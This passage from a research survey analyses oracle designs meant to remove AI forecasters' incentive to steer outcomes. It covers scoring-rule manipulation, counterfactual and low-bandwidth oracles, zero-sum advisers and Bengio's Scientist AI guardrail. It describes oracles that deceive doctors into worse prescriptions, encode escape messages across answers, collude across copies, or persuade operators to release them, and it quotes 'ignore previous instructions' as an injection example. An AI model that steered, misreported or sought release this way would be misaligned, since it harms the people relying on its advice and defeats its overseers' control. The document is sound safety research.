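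A better scoring rule helps only with some questions. If a developer knows a limit on how strongly forecasts can move a yes-or-no event, some proper rule will keep the error as small as the developer likes. But such a rule makes accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Forecasts with little error can also still steer events a lot. In the bank example, the forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an error of zero, but the choice between them changes the chance of a run by 80 percentage points.

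### Advice about which action to take

A natural response is to ask for conditional forecasts. A forecast affects the event because people react to it, so a user can ask what would happen under each possible reaction and then choose one. Many advisers are meant to give conditional forecasts anyway. Karnofsky's tool, for example, lists actions with their probable results. Conditional forecasts remove the original problem but let the adviser influence which action the user picks.

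Othman and Sandholm, two computer scientists, showed how scoring answers for accuracy can reward steering in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), with an example that Hudson retells. Action 1 produces a wanted outcome with probability 0.5, and action 2 produces it with probability 0.25. Suppose the actions are drugs, the wanted outcome is recovery, and a doctor always prescribes the drug with the higher forecast. The adviser earns the logarithmic score on its forecast for the prescribed drug.

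If the adviser is honest about both drugs, the doctor prescribes drug 1. The expected score is

0.5 log 0.5 + 0.5 log 0.5 ≈ −0.69.

Now let the adviser report that drug 1 works with probability 0.2, while remaining honest about drug 2. The doctor prescribes drug 2, and the expected score is

0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75 ≈ −0.56.

The adviser scores better because the outcome is easier to predict with drug 2, which usually fails, than with drug 1, which works half the time. About 25 of every 100 patients recover instead of 50. If a third drug cured only 1% of patients, the adviser could raise its expected score to about −0.06 by rating the other two below 1%.

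The false forecast doesn't lower the adviser's score, because nobody takes drug 1. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) makes the general point that only one decision gets made, so only one of the conditional forecasts can be checked against an outcome. In the drug example, the adviser would look perfectly calibrated to a hospital that audited its record, because the forecast for every prescription would be 25% and about 25% of patients would have recovered.

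Othman and Sandholm proved that no *symmetric* scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, can prevent this if the user always takes the action with the best forecast. No such rule guarantees both that the user ends up with the best action and that the adviser must be honest about that action to get its best score. According to *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), these rules fail because the advice determines which outcome anyone will observe.

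The theorem depends on each of its conditions. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) reviews later work showing that honesty can again be the adviser's best strategy if the user commits to choosing at random, gives every action some chance, and corrects the scores for those chances. A doctor would then sometimes have to prescribe the drug that looked worse. The developer could also drop symmetry and reward the adviser for how good the result was. But someone would then have to define a good result, and an adviser rewarded only for accuracy was attractive largely because it avoided that task.

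Hudson tested how a model learns under this incentive in a toy world with eight actions, eight outcomes and a simulated user with random preferences. He trained a neural network to predict outcomes and let the training signal pass through the network's effect on the user's choice. Its predictions became more accurate for the actions the user took. Their average accuracy over all actions first rose and then fell sharply, and at that point the user's results stopped improving.

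The network's errors reinforced themselves. When it was badly wrong about an action, training pushed it to discourage the user from taking that action and held back corrections that would have made the action more attractive. Hudson deliberately built this incentive into the training, so the experiment shows that a network can learn to steer when its training rewards steering, but not that ordinary training would reward it.

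### When training passes the reward on

The results so far describe the forecast that would score best. Whether a trained model moves towards it depends on how the developer adjusts the model after each score.

Oesterheld and colleagues compare several methods. In the simplest, the model makes a forecast, the event happens, and the developer adjusts the model towards a forecast that would have scored better on that outcome. Because this adjustment treats the outcome as settled, the model isn't rewarded for influencing it, and under suitable conditions the forecasts converge to a fixed point. In the bank example, a model that started at 50% would move down to 10%, while one that started at 70% would move up to 90%. The newspaper could still announce a likely run, but because of where training started, not because the model was rewarded for frightening depositors.

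*Policy-gradient* training, a common form of reinforcement learning, has the model try various answers and makes those with higher rewards more likely. It also reinforces an answer that scored well partly because it affected the event. It would push a bank forecast of 90% closer to certainty. This can happen even if nobody tells the model that it has influence and the developer doesn't know that it does.

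Today's language-model forecasters often learn by methods of this kind, but usually from past events. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events. For each question, the model saw only information from before a cutoff date and produced eight forecasts. Training reinforced the forecasts that scored above the average of the eight. A separate program had determined the outcome from later news without seeing any forecast. Because the events had already happened, no forecast could affect the outcome it was scored on.

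Training on live questions removes that protection. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present *FutureWorld*, a reinforcement learning environment that rewards predictive agents based on real outcomes. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), the system gathers evidence on questions that are still open and receives its reward once they resolve. This could reward steering only if the forecasts also reached people able to affect the events, for example if a company trained on live questions and published the forecasts to investors.

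Hudson lists four pathways by which a model might come to steer even if nobody deliberately trains it through its own influence. The most concrete is selection by something other than gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks. Suppose a company runs ten versions of a forecaster in ten cities and each year keeps those with the best records. The company will tend to keep a version whose forecasts happen to make its city more predictable, even if nothing inside that version represents its own influence. Hudson's examples are economic competition and population-based training, in which developers train many models side by side and copy the most successful. Companies already choose products by their track records, so this pathway needs no new technology. But the advantage from influence would have to be large enough to stand out from luck, and Hudson gives no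 example of a deployed forecaster that came to steer this way.

A second pathway is search, in which the system compares possible forecasts and picks the one with the best expected score. A programmer could build this today by making expected accuracy the parameter *P* in Karnofsky's tool and including the effect of displaying the forecast in the calculation. A neural network might also learn such a search on its own, but this is more speculative because the network would have to represent both its score and its readers' reactions. Hudson's pathway, in which powerful models are built without gradient-based training, is the most speculative because it depends on methods that may never replace current ones.

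The remaining pathway, generalisation, matters most for forecasters trained on past events. During training, a model that reports what it expects gives the same answers as one that picks whichever forecast will score best, because no forecast can change the past. The two differ only after deployment, when people act on the answers. Hudson worries that a model may have learned to pick the best-scoring forecast and will begin to steer once it detects that it can. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a more reassuring possibility, in which a model trained on historical data never learns to take its own effects into account.

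This pathway is speculative too, and a developer can't tell from the scoring rule which kind of model they will get. Turtel and colleagues compared models trained with five rules that all reward the same honest report. The average gap between forecast probabilities and how often events happened still ranged from 4.3 to 9.5 percentage points, although the main comparison used only one training run per rule. More tests on past questions wouldn't help either, since both kinds of model would give the same answers. A developer would have to use questions where the model has evidence that its answer will change the outcome.

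## Oracle designs that remove the reward for steering

An oracle can score well on accuracy by predicting the outcome or by giving an answer that changes the outcome to match. Researchers have proposed several ways to reward only accurate prediction. A *causal influence diagram*, a chart of what affects what, shows where each proposal intervenes. It uses squares for a system's choices, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else.

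*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses these diagrams to represent question-answering systems. One arrow runs from the answer to the reward and another from the state of the world to the reward, because the reward depends on how well the two match. In ordinary supervised learning, the answer has no influence on the world. But if people trade on a share-price forecast before anyone scores it, there is also an arrow from the answer to the world. The answer can then also affect the reward by changing the world, and steering can increase the reward only in this way.

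### Hiding some of the answers

The best-known way to remove the reward for steering is the counterfactual oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed it for a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would get people to release it, and release would earn it the highest possible reward. In that case, an ordinary oracle would always give such an answer.

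In their design, a random event called an erasure occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer. The rest of the time, the operators give the oracle a reward of zero and switch it off before they read its answer. The reward is

*R* = *I*<sub>*E*</sub> × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *F* is the quantity asked about, *o* is the answer, *S* is a proper scoring rule, and *I*<sub>*E*</sub> is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise.

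Suppose erasures happen 1% of the time. A manipulative answer gains nothing in the 99% of cases where people read it and scores badly in the 1% where they don't, so the oracle does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes this as alternating between two modes. When people read the answer, it can affect the world, but the reward doesn't depend on what happens. The reward depends on what happens only when the answer is erased, and an answer nobody reads can't affect the world.

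Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, company number *i* earned 26 − *i*. A published forecast was partly self-fulfilling, and the company then earned 70% of its unread profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on published forecasts did not. For example, it would forecast 6 for a company that would earn 6 unread, and after publication the company would earn

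0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

To stay accurate after publication, a forecast *p* would have to satisfy *p* = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6*p*, which gives *p* = 10.5. Training did not reward the network for reporting 10.5, because the network never received a score for a published forecast.

Whether this is a defect depends on the question. Someone who asks about future dangers usually wants to know what will happen if nobody reacts, and Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, notes that a good warning should prevent what it predicts. But Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that once someone has read the answer, it no longer describes the world they live in. In the earlier bank example, a counterfactual oracle would estimate for the newspaper how likely a run was without a published forecast, leaving out any panic that publication might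 cause.

The scoring has to be automatic because a person who graded a hidden answer would have read it. This limits the oracle to questions like "What will this share price be in three months?", which a machine can score from a source chosen in advance. "Will this treatment work?" qualifies only if doctors give the treatment even after the answer is erased, because otherwise there is no result to score. Learning is also slow. If 1% of answers are erased, a developer would need about 50,000 questions to get 500 scored answers.

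After an erasure, the users can't just ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle may predict that they will. Its best answer then describes a world in which people have read the second oracle's forecast. The same thing could happen by accident if several firms built their own counterfactual oracles to forecast the stock market. Each oracle would learn on days when its own forecast was hidden but its rivals' forecasts were moving prices. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a forum post about the design, worried that such oracles would learn manipulative predictions from one another. To avoid this, the firms would have to hide all their forecasts at the same time.

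The post treats the design as continuous supervised learning on examples drawn at random from live use. This has an advantage over training on past events because a model can't predict which of its live answers the operators will hide.

The post also lists problems the design doesn't solve. One is that training might produce a model that pursues something other than its score on the current question. If it also cared about later scores, it could use an answer that people read today to make next week's hidden question easier. Some commenters expected gradient descent to remove this concern for later scores, because it reduces accuracy on the current question. Another thought a model might naturally carry the concern across the artificial boundary between questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke's safety argument therefore assumes an oracle that maximises the reward they specified, and doesn't establish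 that training would produce one.

### Erasures in an imagined world

Holtman's version applies a method called counterfactual planning and doesn't need to hide any real answers. The system first learns from past observations how the world changes after it displays an answer. It then builds a model, the planning world, in which its screen stays blank. It finds the text that would best predict events in the planning world and displays that text on the real screen. The reward depends only on the planning world, which the displayed answer can't affect.

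Users of this oracle always get an answer, but the system has to predict what people do after seeing a blank screen, and its records contain no examples of that. Holtman interprets occasionally erasing real answers as exploration that would supply the missing examples. The system might instead learn from occasions when people received the answer to an unrelated question, which told them as little about the current question as a blank screen would. If it learns people's reactions wrongly, its answers will be wrong too. The difficulty with a second oracle also remains, because people in the planning world might consult one when they see the blank screen.

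### Short lists of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose its answers only from a list that its operators believe to be safe. The design leaves every arrow in the diagram, so people read every answer and the reward depends on what happens next. An answer from a list of *n* options carries at most log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits of information. The name of one of 26 companies carries at most about 4.7 bits, while a string of ten freely chosen letters can carry 47. The operators hope that the list is too short to contain anything that would persuade them to release the machine.

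The reward must cover only one question. Ten yes-or-no answers may each be harmless, but together they can encode any of 1,024 messages. An oracle rewarded for its total score over the ten questions could sacrifice accuracy on some of them to send a dangerous message.

Using several oracles can create the same problem. Suppose the operators trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. This is safe if they can check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second. But if they can check the halves only together, each oracle can contribute half of a dangerous message, and both gain if the message gets them released.

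Limiting an oracle to a short list of possible answers does not prevent self-fulfilling answers. The safest questions are those whose best answer would be the same if the oracle stayed silent. Suppose the oracle must name the company that will earn the most, and the top companies would earn 25, 24, 23 and 22 if it said nothing. If being named adds 0.5 to a company's profit, only the leader can come first. If it adds 2.5, any of the top three will come first if named, so the oracle can choose which of them wins and still be right.

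Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this design can handle questions that need human judgement. If a funder wants to know which research project is most promising, it can fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice turned out. What counts as "better" can be entirely subjective. But this gives the oracle a reason to choose projects that will impress the judges. Armstrong had earlier raised a similar objection to tools that people reward for good summaries.

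The number of bits in an answer is also a poor measure of its possible effect. In the bank example, one bit is enough to choose between the forecasts of 10% and 90%. The low-bandwidth oracle was meant to prevent escape, and it protects much less against harm from an ordinary, permitted answer.

### Advisers in competition

In the earlier drug example, a single adviser improved its logarithmic score by talking the doctor out of drug 1, which cures half of patients, and into drug 2, which cures a quarter but is easier to predict. Hudson removes this gain by adding at least one more adviser and giving each of them its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others:

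*S*<sub>*i*</sub> = *s*<sub>*i*</sub> − average of *s*<sub>*j*</sub> over all other advisers *j*.

Suppose a doctor has two advisers, A and B, whose scores always add up to zero, and B is honest. For each drug, the doctor believes the more favourable forecast, and then prescribes the drug that looks best.

| Adviser A's report | Drug prescribed | A's accuracy | B's accuracy | A's final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
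| Honest about both drugs | 1 | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| Rates drug 1 at 20% | 1 | −0.916 | −0.693 | −0.223 |
| Rates drug 2 at 60% | 2 | −0.815 | −0.562 | −0.253 |

Underrating drug 1 no longer works, because the doctor believes B. Overrating drug 2 does change the prescription, but A is then scored on a false forecast, while B benefits from the drug being more predictable. Even if A could get drug 2 prescribed while rating it correctly, both advisers would score −0.562, and A's reward, the difference between the scores, would be zero. A's answer can still influence what happens in the world, but a more predictable world raises both advisers' accuracy equally, so the subtraction cancels the gain.

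Hudson proved that if all the advisers know the true chances, the doctor chooses the best drug and the advisers are honest about it in every equilibrium, meaning every set of reports that no adviser could gain by changing alone. No other kind of scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can achieve this. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are very unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in.

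He then tested zero-sum scoring in the same toy world where ordinary training had taught a network to steer. In one version, the network competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, he used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two different forecasts from one model. In both versions, the forecasts became more accurate for all actions, and the simulated user's results kept improving after they had levelled off under ordinary training.

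Zero-sum scoring also reduced steering in a network that had already learned it. The frozen-copy version did about as well as training that ignored the forecast's effect on the user's choice, which is unsurprising because the two methods adjust the network in nearly the same way. The dropout version reduced steering faster and by a larger amount. Hudson suspects this was because the user tried a wider range of actions.

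The result depends on the advisers competing. If both rate drug 1 at 20%, the doctor prescribes drug 2 and both score zero, the same as if they had been honest. Either could gain 0.223 by telling the truth about drug 1, so the arrangement is unstable between advisers that care only about their own scores. Two copies of one model might still make the same choice every time, and then neither would expose the other. Shared ignorance is harder to fix, because if both advisers have learned from the same misleading trial, both will be wrong and score zero, and their scores won't reveal the mistake.

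An adviser that knows more than its rival may again gain from steering. Suppose the doctor averages the two forecasts, and B wrongly believes, and honestly reports, that drug 2 works for 40% of patients. If A rates drug 1 at 14% and drug 2 at its true 25%, drug 2 has the slightly higher average, and the doctor prescribes it. A then gains about 0.05 from B's mistake, and its forecast about drug 1 is never tested. B could prevent this only by misreporting too. Hudson's theorems exclude such cases by assuming that the advisers have the same information, and he leaves relaxing that assumption to future work.

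### Forecasts for each decision

Sometimes no single forecast can be right, because the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose a government orders social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak exceeds 50%, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. A forecast above 50% then prevents the outbreak it predicts, and a lower forecast allows the outbreak to happen. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses this example to show the value of conditional forecasts. A conditional forecast such as "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government decides.

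In the diagram, the forecast affects the number of cases only through the government's decision, so holding that decision fixed blocks the route from forecast to outcome. Boeken and colleagues proved that if we know only the diagram, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the listed decisions block every such route. In practice, a decision can be described too vaguely to block the route. Hudson imagines a professor who asks how much he would enjoy lunch at each of several restaurants. If the forecast for a restaurant is low, he might order the cheapest dish there and not enjoy it. To prevent this, the forecasts would have to specify the dish as well as the restaurant.

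The forecast still influences the decision, so an adviser can still push the doctor towards the more predictable drug. Boeken and colleagues extended the earlier impossibility result by showing that when people react to forecasts in some ways, ordinary proper scores reward a false forecast even about the action that people take. They also offered two solutions.

The first solution rewards the adviser mainly for how well things turn out. Let *U* be the benefit to the user, such as 1 for a recovery and 0 otherwise, and let *S′* be an accuracy score between 0 and 1. The adviser receives

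*U* + Δ × *S′*,

where Δ is smaller than the gap in expected benefit between any two actions. In the drug example the gap is 0.25, so Δ could be 0.2. If *S′* is 1 minus the squared error, honesty earns 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 on average. Getting drug 2 prescribed earns 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8125, or about 0.41. The accuracy bonus can never make up for the patients who fail to recover. But this adviser is openly rewarded for its influence, so if someone defines the benefit badly, it has a reason to steer towards the wrong result.

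The second solution subtracts the part of the score that comes from predictability and leaves only the penalty for misreporting. The real chances are unknown, so the scorer estimates the penalty from repeated cases. If *n* patients take a drug, a fraction *p̂* recover and the forecast was *f*, the estimate for that drug is

(*p̂* − *f*)² − *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/(*n* − 1).

Suppose two patients take drug 1 after an honest forecast of 50%. Half the time exactly one recovers, and the penalty is −0.25. The rest of the time both or neither recover, and it is +0.25, so the average penalty is zero. An honest forecast for drug 2 also has an average penalty of zero, so the adviser gains nothing by getting the more predictable drug prescribed.

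However, the adviser faces no penalty for a false forecast about the drug that nobody takes, so the method removes the reward for steering without giving the adviser a reason to help the doctor choose well. The method also needs at least two outcomes for each action under the same forecast. A hospital can supply those, but a newspaper writing about one bank cannot.

### Reporting a range

An oracle with no reward for steering may still have to choose among several accurate answers. If it is scored only on the penalty for misreporting, the three fixed points in the bank example are tied. Heitzig worries that whatever rule breaks the tie could serve a hidden goal. He would therefore have the oracle report a set of values, chosen by a rule that leaves it no discretion.

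The rule builds a set of outcomes, starting with what would happen if the oracle gave no information. It adds what would happen if the oracle reported that outcome, then what would happen if it reported any part of the enlarged set, and so on until nothing new appears. For the company that would earn 6 if nobody read the forecast, this gives 6, 7.8, 8.88 and so on towards 10.5. If investors respond to a range as they would to some value within it, the simplest version of the answer is "between 6 and 10.5". The low end is the counterfactual oracle's answer, and the high end is the self-consistent forecast.

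A range can still leave out a forecast that would come true. If the bank had an 8.1% chance of a run without any forecast, the same procedure would give a range of 8.1% to 10%, even though a forecast of 90% would also come true. Heitzig has a variant that includes every self-consistent forecast, but its range here would be 8.1% to 90%, which is of little use to a depositor. Both versions require the oracle to know how people would respond to each possible answer. Developers would also struggle to train an oracle to give such answers, because proper scoring rules are hard to design for sets of probabilities.

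### Use in real systems

None of these works reports using its design to train a deployed model. Armstrong and O'Rourke's network had a single hidden layer of 128 units, Hudson's experiments took place in a randomly generated toy world, and Boeken and colleagues tested their estimates on synthetic data. Hudson names more complex environments, especially ones with real-world data, as the next step.

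Zero-sum scoring is also hard to combine with the way developers build language models, which learn mostly from text that their predictions can't affect. Someone replying in the discussion under *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* accepts this difficulty, and doubts that any training on predictions that have no effect can create incentives that carry over to predictions that do.

The counterfactual oracle is closer to existing practice. Forecasters trained on past news already learn from outcomes that their answers could not have influenced. To implement the full design, a company would have to withhold a random share of its live forecasts from customers and staff, wait for the outcomes, and train only on the withheld forecasts.

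## Scientist AI: a predictor trained without reward for consequences

The designs in the previous section mostly change how people score an oracle's answers. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, also wants to change what the system learns from. His proposal, Scientist AI, is a predictor that learns to explain what people say instead of imitating it. Its training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to pursue the idea, as described in Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*.

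In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. They foresaw three uses: helping scientists, helping researchers build more intelligent AI safely, and serving as a *guardrail* that blocks another system's action when the estimated harm passes a threshold. The proposal contains no equations, but *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) later gave a formal safety argument.

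Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues argue that two steps in training current language models could each give a model goals that nobody chose and that its answers don't reveal. Models first learn to imitate human text, which may teach them human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward the answers that human raters prefer, which favours answers chosen for their effect on the rater.

### One question, from sources to answer

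The newspaper from the earlier example wants to know whether a bank will suffer a run this month. Scientist AI first rewrites its sources as statements that are either true or false. If a columnist wrote "The bank is insolvent", the system records who wrote those words and when, which is true even if the columnist is wrong. Bengio and colleagues call this a communication act. Only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements enter the data as plain facts, so the system would treat the bank's press release as a communication act too.

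The paper's example is a claim by the Flat Earth Society that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The system records that the society made the claim, but it can still give the claim itself a negligible probability because it conflicts with most of the other data. Rewriting statements this way also gives some protection against instructions hidden in documents, since "ignore previous instructions" becomes a record that someone wrote those words.

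The predictor, *Q*, then estimates the probability *Q*(*y* | *x*) that statement *y* is true if *x* is. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, *P*<sub>*n*</sub>(*y* | *x*), the probability given by updating a broad prior belief on all *n* records. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it approximates this target, even though the target may be wrong when the data are poor.

A predictor trained only on records of what people wrote might learn only what people tend to write. Another component, the explainer, therefore proposes unobserved statements that could account for the records. Whenever someone claims *X*, these statements must include "*X* is true". A single fact, such as a shortage of cash, could explain the columnist's article, a queue outside a branch and a falling share price. Bengio and colleagues expect such facts to explain the data better than a separate explanation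 for each text.

This is an assumption, and it is weakest where measurements are scarce. If nearly every source repeats the same claim, they might agree because it is true or because they copied one another. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the assumption with pairs of questions, one about whether a claim is true and the other about whether someone would say it.

For the bank, the explainer might propose "The bank has enough cash to pay everyone likely to withdraw". Suppose the predictor gives this a 95% chance of being true, and puts the chance of a run at 4% if it is true and 86% if it is false. The overall chance of a run is

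0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.86 = 0.081.

A real system would average over many sets of proposed statements, and could show them to the reader as its reasons.

The 8.1% figure applies only if the newspaper publishes nothing. The scaffold, the ordinary code around the predictor, next uses the predictor to estimate what would happen if the newspaper published each possible forecast. In the earlier example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true if published. The scaffold selects one of these by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as taking the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, here the 10% forecast.

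The guardrail then compares the risk of releasing this answer with the risk of withholding it. Let *H* be a harmful event that the designers have specified, and let logit *p* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the log-odds of a probability *p*. The guardrail calculates

logit *Q*(*H* | release) − logit *Q*(*H* | withhold)

and returns "no prediction" if the result is at least *α*, a threshold set in advance. If *H* is a bank run, publishing the 10% forecast raises the log-odds by about 0.23, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would release it. Publishing 90% would raise them by about 4.6, and the guardrail would block it.

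The same guardrail could screen the actions of an AI agent built by another company. But the guardrail is also a Scientist AI predictor, used to answer a different question. If one predictor both produces answers and checks them for harm, a single flaw could cause a harmful answer and also keep the check from detecting the harm. The safety argument is mainly about how likely training is to produce a predictor with such a flaw.

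### What training may not reward

The central requirement is *consequence-invariance*, the property of a training process that never selects a model for the effects of its deployed answers. Bengio and colleagues apply it to the training objective, to the way training updates the model and to the choice among saved versions. It forbids several common methods:

- reinforcement learning that rewards a model for what happens in the world after it answers
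- training on human approval, where an answer earns more by pleasing the person who rates it
- choosing among saved versions by how accurate they proved after deployment, when their own forecasts may have influenced events.

The rule also forbids rewards for good consequences, such as preventing harm, because they would train the predictor to choose answers for their effects. Only the scaffold and the guardrail may take consequences into account, and they must use explicit criteria. The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, as long as its score depends only on how well its predictions match the posterior.

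Reinforcement learning on old news, which some of the forecasters described earlier use, seems compatible with the plain version of this rule, but training on live questions could break it. If the newspaper publishes a forecast and a run follows, the rule lets the developer add the run to later training data, but only as one more record to explain. A developer who follows the rule can still sell to customers who keep whichever predictor has the best track record, which would bring back the selection that Hudson described with competing forecasters.

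The formal definition involves shuffling possible futures that are equally likely under the prior, while leaving the past unchanged. If *σ* is such a shuffle and *J* is the training objective, then *J*(*Q*) must equal *J*(*σQ*), where *σQ* is the predictor *Q* with its answers shuffled in the same way. The training steps must have the same symmetry. The objective then can't score one predictor above another merely because it leads to a different one of these futures.

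Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. The chance of a step up equals the predictor's forecast, as long as that forecast is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is accurate. The predictor could forecast 75% whenever the number is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above 5, which would push the number towards 5 without the predictor ever giving a false probability.

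A consequence-invariant predictor can't herd towards 5, because it has to treat up and down as mirror images. If it forecasts a 75% chance of a step up at 3, it must forecast a 25% chance of a step up at −3, whereas herding towards 5 requires 75% at both. But the definition allows herding towards 0, which stays the same when up and down are swapped. The protection against herding therefore depends on which futures the prior treats as interchangeable.

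The honest posterior always has this symmetry, but a half-trained network will make asymmetric errors. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the symmetry of the training process, not of every predictor along the way. They admit that the formal property is hard to certify from a system's behaviour, and they leave its exact relation to the plain rule for future work.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

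Not rewarding steering doesn't guarantee that training will never produce a predictor that steers. Training starts from a random network and passes through many imperfect ones, and some of those might be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its answers, after passing through the guardrail, would together raise the log-odds of *H* by more than a limit, *A*<sub>safe</sub>, compared with giving no answers at all. Their main theorem is

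P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>.

Both factors rely on sorting predictors into bands by loss, the overall distance of a predictor's answers from the honest posterior. *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band.

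Suppose that in every band at most one random predictor in a billion is dangerous, and that training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common. Then at most one trained predictor in a million is dangerous, however training moves predictors between bands. The proof is little more than this multiplication. The theorem assumes that a finite *C*<sub>bad</sub> exists, and the bound is useful only if the product is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that it is small but offer no measurements.

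They expect *R*<sub>shell</sub> to be small because the harms they consider require many errors that fit together. In their example, a guardrail checks a mental-health chatbot, and *H* is severe harm to many initially healthy users. To cause *H*, the chatbot might need to send 100 harmful messages to each of 100 users, and the guardrail would have to wrongly pass all 10,000. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

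Bengio and colleagues call these numbers illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the example is persuasive largely because it does. A network could learn to treat messages in a warm tone as safe, and might then pass all 10,000 harmful messages. The share of dangerous predictors would then be closer to the share that learn this shortcut. *R*<sub>shell</sub> is also larger for harms that need only one or two wrong answers, such as a mistake about a lethal dose. It is usually larger under stricter limits on acceptable risk too, because more predictors then count as dangerous.

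Their case for a small *C*<sub>bad</sub> rests on consequence-invariance. Training receives no signal about the effects of deployed answers, so it can favour dangerous predictors only by accident, if they share some feature that training does respond to. The shortcut about warm messages could be such a feature, because it is easy to learn and usually right. Training can penalize errors like this heavily only if it includes enough of the questions that the guardrail will ask. A shortcut that fails only in rare conversations might still add little to the loss.

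A more detailed version of the bound separates these influences. For predictors in band *B* at training step *t*, the dangerous share is at most

exp[*K*<sub>*B*</sub>(*t*) + *K*<sub>*B*</sub><sup>*μ*</sup> + log *N*<sub>*H*</sub>(*B*) − *d*<sub>*B*</sub>Ψ<sub>*B*</sub>].

*K*<sub>*B*</sub>(*t*) measures how far the features visible to training, such as gradients, happen to single out dangerous predictors. *K*<sub>*B*</sub><sup>*μ*</sup> measures any bias towards them in the random starting networks, and *N*<sub>*H*</sub>(*B*) counts the patterns of error that would cause the harm. The last term measures how rare those patterns are. It is the product of *d*<sub>*B*</sub>, roughly the number of questions a predictor can answer, and a rate Ψ<sub>*B*</sub>. Bengio and colleagues expect this term to outweigh the others because *d*<sub>*B*</sub> is astronomically large. They acknowledge that it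 can become very small if harmful errors lie along directions in which a network can change greatly without affecting its loss.

Experiments could show that these expectations are wrong. Researchers could train many predictors, search those with similar losses for dangerous ones, and test whether their gradients predict which ones are dangerous. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is small, but finding none would not confirm it, because a search can miss rare cases. Researchers also can't sample random networks to estimate the share of dangerous predictors in the loss bands that matter most, because random networks almost never reach a low loss by chance.

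A simpler argument does not rely on the claim about *C*<sub>bad</sub>. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the honest posterior, so the system is safe in the limit if the posterior is safe when combined with the guardrail. That condition also needs checking, because the risks from many individually acceptable answers can add up. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 and the effects accumulated, a one-in-a-million chance would become about 2%. The designers would have to limit the total risk as well as the risk of each answer.

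LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. In the formal argument, the same training target serves both. Safety still trades off against usefulness, however, because a more cautious guardrail withholds more answers that people could have used.

### Risks outside the argument

The argument covers only the danger that the predictor is itself misaligned, not errors caused by too little data or computing power. The theorem also defines danger relative to the honest posterior. If no record suggests that a new chemical is toxic, the posterior may assign it a low risk, and a predictor that recommends it would not count as dangerous even if the chemical poisoned people. Bengio and colleagues also assume that nobody has rigged the data or the prior, and they leave interactions among several predictors to later work.

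The 2026 paper also states what rewriting the sources must achieve but gives no complete algorithm for doing it. Someone would have to build software that separates measurements from mere claims across a vast body of text. The software would make errors, and an attacker might learn to fool it.

The argument also does not cover agents built on the predictor. A loop like the one described earlier could query the predictor for the next action most likely to achieve a goal, then carry it out. The safety of the whole system would depend on the loop, the goal and the guardrail.

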